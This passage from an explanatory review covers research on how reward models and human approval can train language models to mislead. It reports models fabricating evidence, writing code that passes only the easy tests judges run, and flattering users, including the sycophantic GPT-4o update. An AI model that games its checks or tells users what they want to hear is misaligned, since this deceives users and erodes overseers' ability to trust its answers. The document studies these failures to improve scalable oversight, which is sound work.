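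In their 2026 experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that scored a single solution, because the judge comparing two solutions preferred some for reasons other than correctness. Unlike these pairs of solutions, the two cases in double consultancy always disagree.

Roger points out two more differences. Reward models usually score responses on more than persuasiveness, and they may already have learned the right answer in their own training. That should help on ordinary questions of fact, even if the rater was fooled. It won't help on questions whose answers no one knows yet, which are the ones that worry researchers in scalable oversight.

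Open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, describes RLHF better than the version that assigns the answer by coin toss. The comparison is still loose for everyday questions, because raters and reward models can often recognize a good answer. It is much closer when neither can check the answer.

### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the answers before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code for difficult problems, and the code counted as correct only if it passed every test.

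The reading model's reward came from one of two reward models. The general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the task-specific one on human judgements collected by Khan and colleagues. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

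The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. They evaluated answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judges' error rate |
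|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures in the table are enough to work out where the extra approval went, since

share of all answers that are wrong but accepted = (approval + error rate − correctness)/2.

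If correctness had not changed, this share would have risen by about 8 points with the general reward, 11 with the task-specific reward and 14 in programming. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, people also accepted fewer correct answers.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests people write. One of its programs passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't taking less care.

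Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### A dispute about the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. During training, it received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that these excerpts lacked information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't receive the story, so they couldn't assess whether an argument was faithful to it.

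When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of the model defaulting to one letter.

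Restoring the missing text accounts for most of this improvement. When the researchers kept the new model and instructions but cut text from the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the model or the instructions.

Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the information to imitate people who can't check a long article. That is a reasonable way to build a weak judge, and debate experiments hide the story from the judge for the same reason. But it doesn't explain why the advocate couldn't read the story either. A consultant knows which answer is right, whereas this model mostly had to guess and could improve only by sounding better. The reading results therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF would mislead people.

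The results still show that a model can learn to persuade people by training against a reward model. Unlike the reward models, the human judges could look at the story, but they accepted many more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how people would have judged the corrected model.

The programming results are less affected. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut short roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, so the model had a real chance to write a correct program. The experiment also shows that an automatic check protects against misleading answers only if it is thorough, because a program that passed two easy tests was rewarded even if it worked on little else.

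### Telling users what they want to hear

A model can also win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. Sycophancy is more familiar than the deception in the story experiments and takes less skill. A model that chooses its own answer can pick the one the user already believes, whereas a consultant may have to argue against what the judge thinks.

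In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To see whether human ratings encouraged it, they labelled 15,000 pairs of responses and looked for features that predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

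The researchers also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic response, because the researchers had picked the most appealing of 4,096 and the corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

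Claude 2's reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on arguments that users liked. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced sycophancy on two other measures, and the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Human approval contributed to the problem but wasn't the only cause.

A larger analysis suggests that raters only weakly prefer responses that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much the responses in three collections of human ratings validated the user's claims.

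| Collection | Preferred response more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (website users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more validating response about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. So the result depends heavily on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to consider.

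These findings are evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. They are less reassuring about training, because training can amplify a 59% preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model may learn a general habit of agreeing from ratings where agreement was mostly deserved.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of N responses made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so stronger training wouldn't make every answer worse.

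### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

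The tests before release also relied partly on user approval, which is a poor way to detect whether a model has learned to please users. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other evaluations looked good, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

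In the GPT-4o episode, users rated the responses to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because users with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it. Independent raters may not share the mistake. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from users and feedback from hired annotators, so the episode is stronger evidence about user feedback than about annotator feedback.

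A model can also give a sycophantic answer without a rater there to approve it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. Changing the reward might not remove that effect.

### Putting an opponent into the reward

An opponent should lower *d*, because a wrong answer now has to survive criticism to earn approval. It may also lower *h*, but if *d* falls more than *h*, the model's advantage from being right grows.

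In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and also seems to have changed how the judge worked. Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, whereas a judge with a critic kept working through the solution and the objections step by step.

But the critic also learns to win approval. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to confirm correct solutions, yet its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Training was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and used only half of each batch to improve solutions. A critic helps only if it recognizes correct answers better than the judge does alone, as Elasky and colleagues found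 for reward labels on code and logic.

An automatic check is still better where one exists, at least for accuracy. But the model trained with an answer key showed a larger gap between its rewards on training problems and on new ones, which Kenton and colleagues can't yet explain. They think the most important open question is whether debate training also works on tasks without an answer key.

Sycophancy may be a harder case, because the judge often starts by wanting the wrong answer to be true. Of the people who began the COVID-19 debates with a mistaken view, 55% still held it at the end. If these people's verdicts were the only reward, a model would do slightly better by agreeing with their initial view, even with an opponent present.
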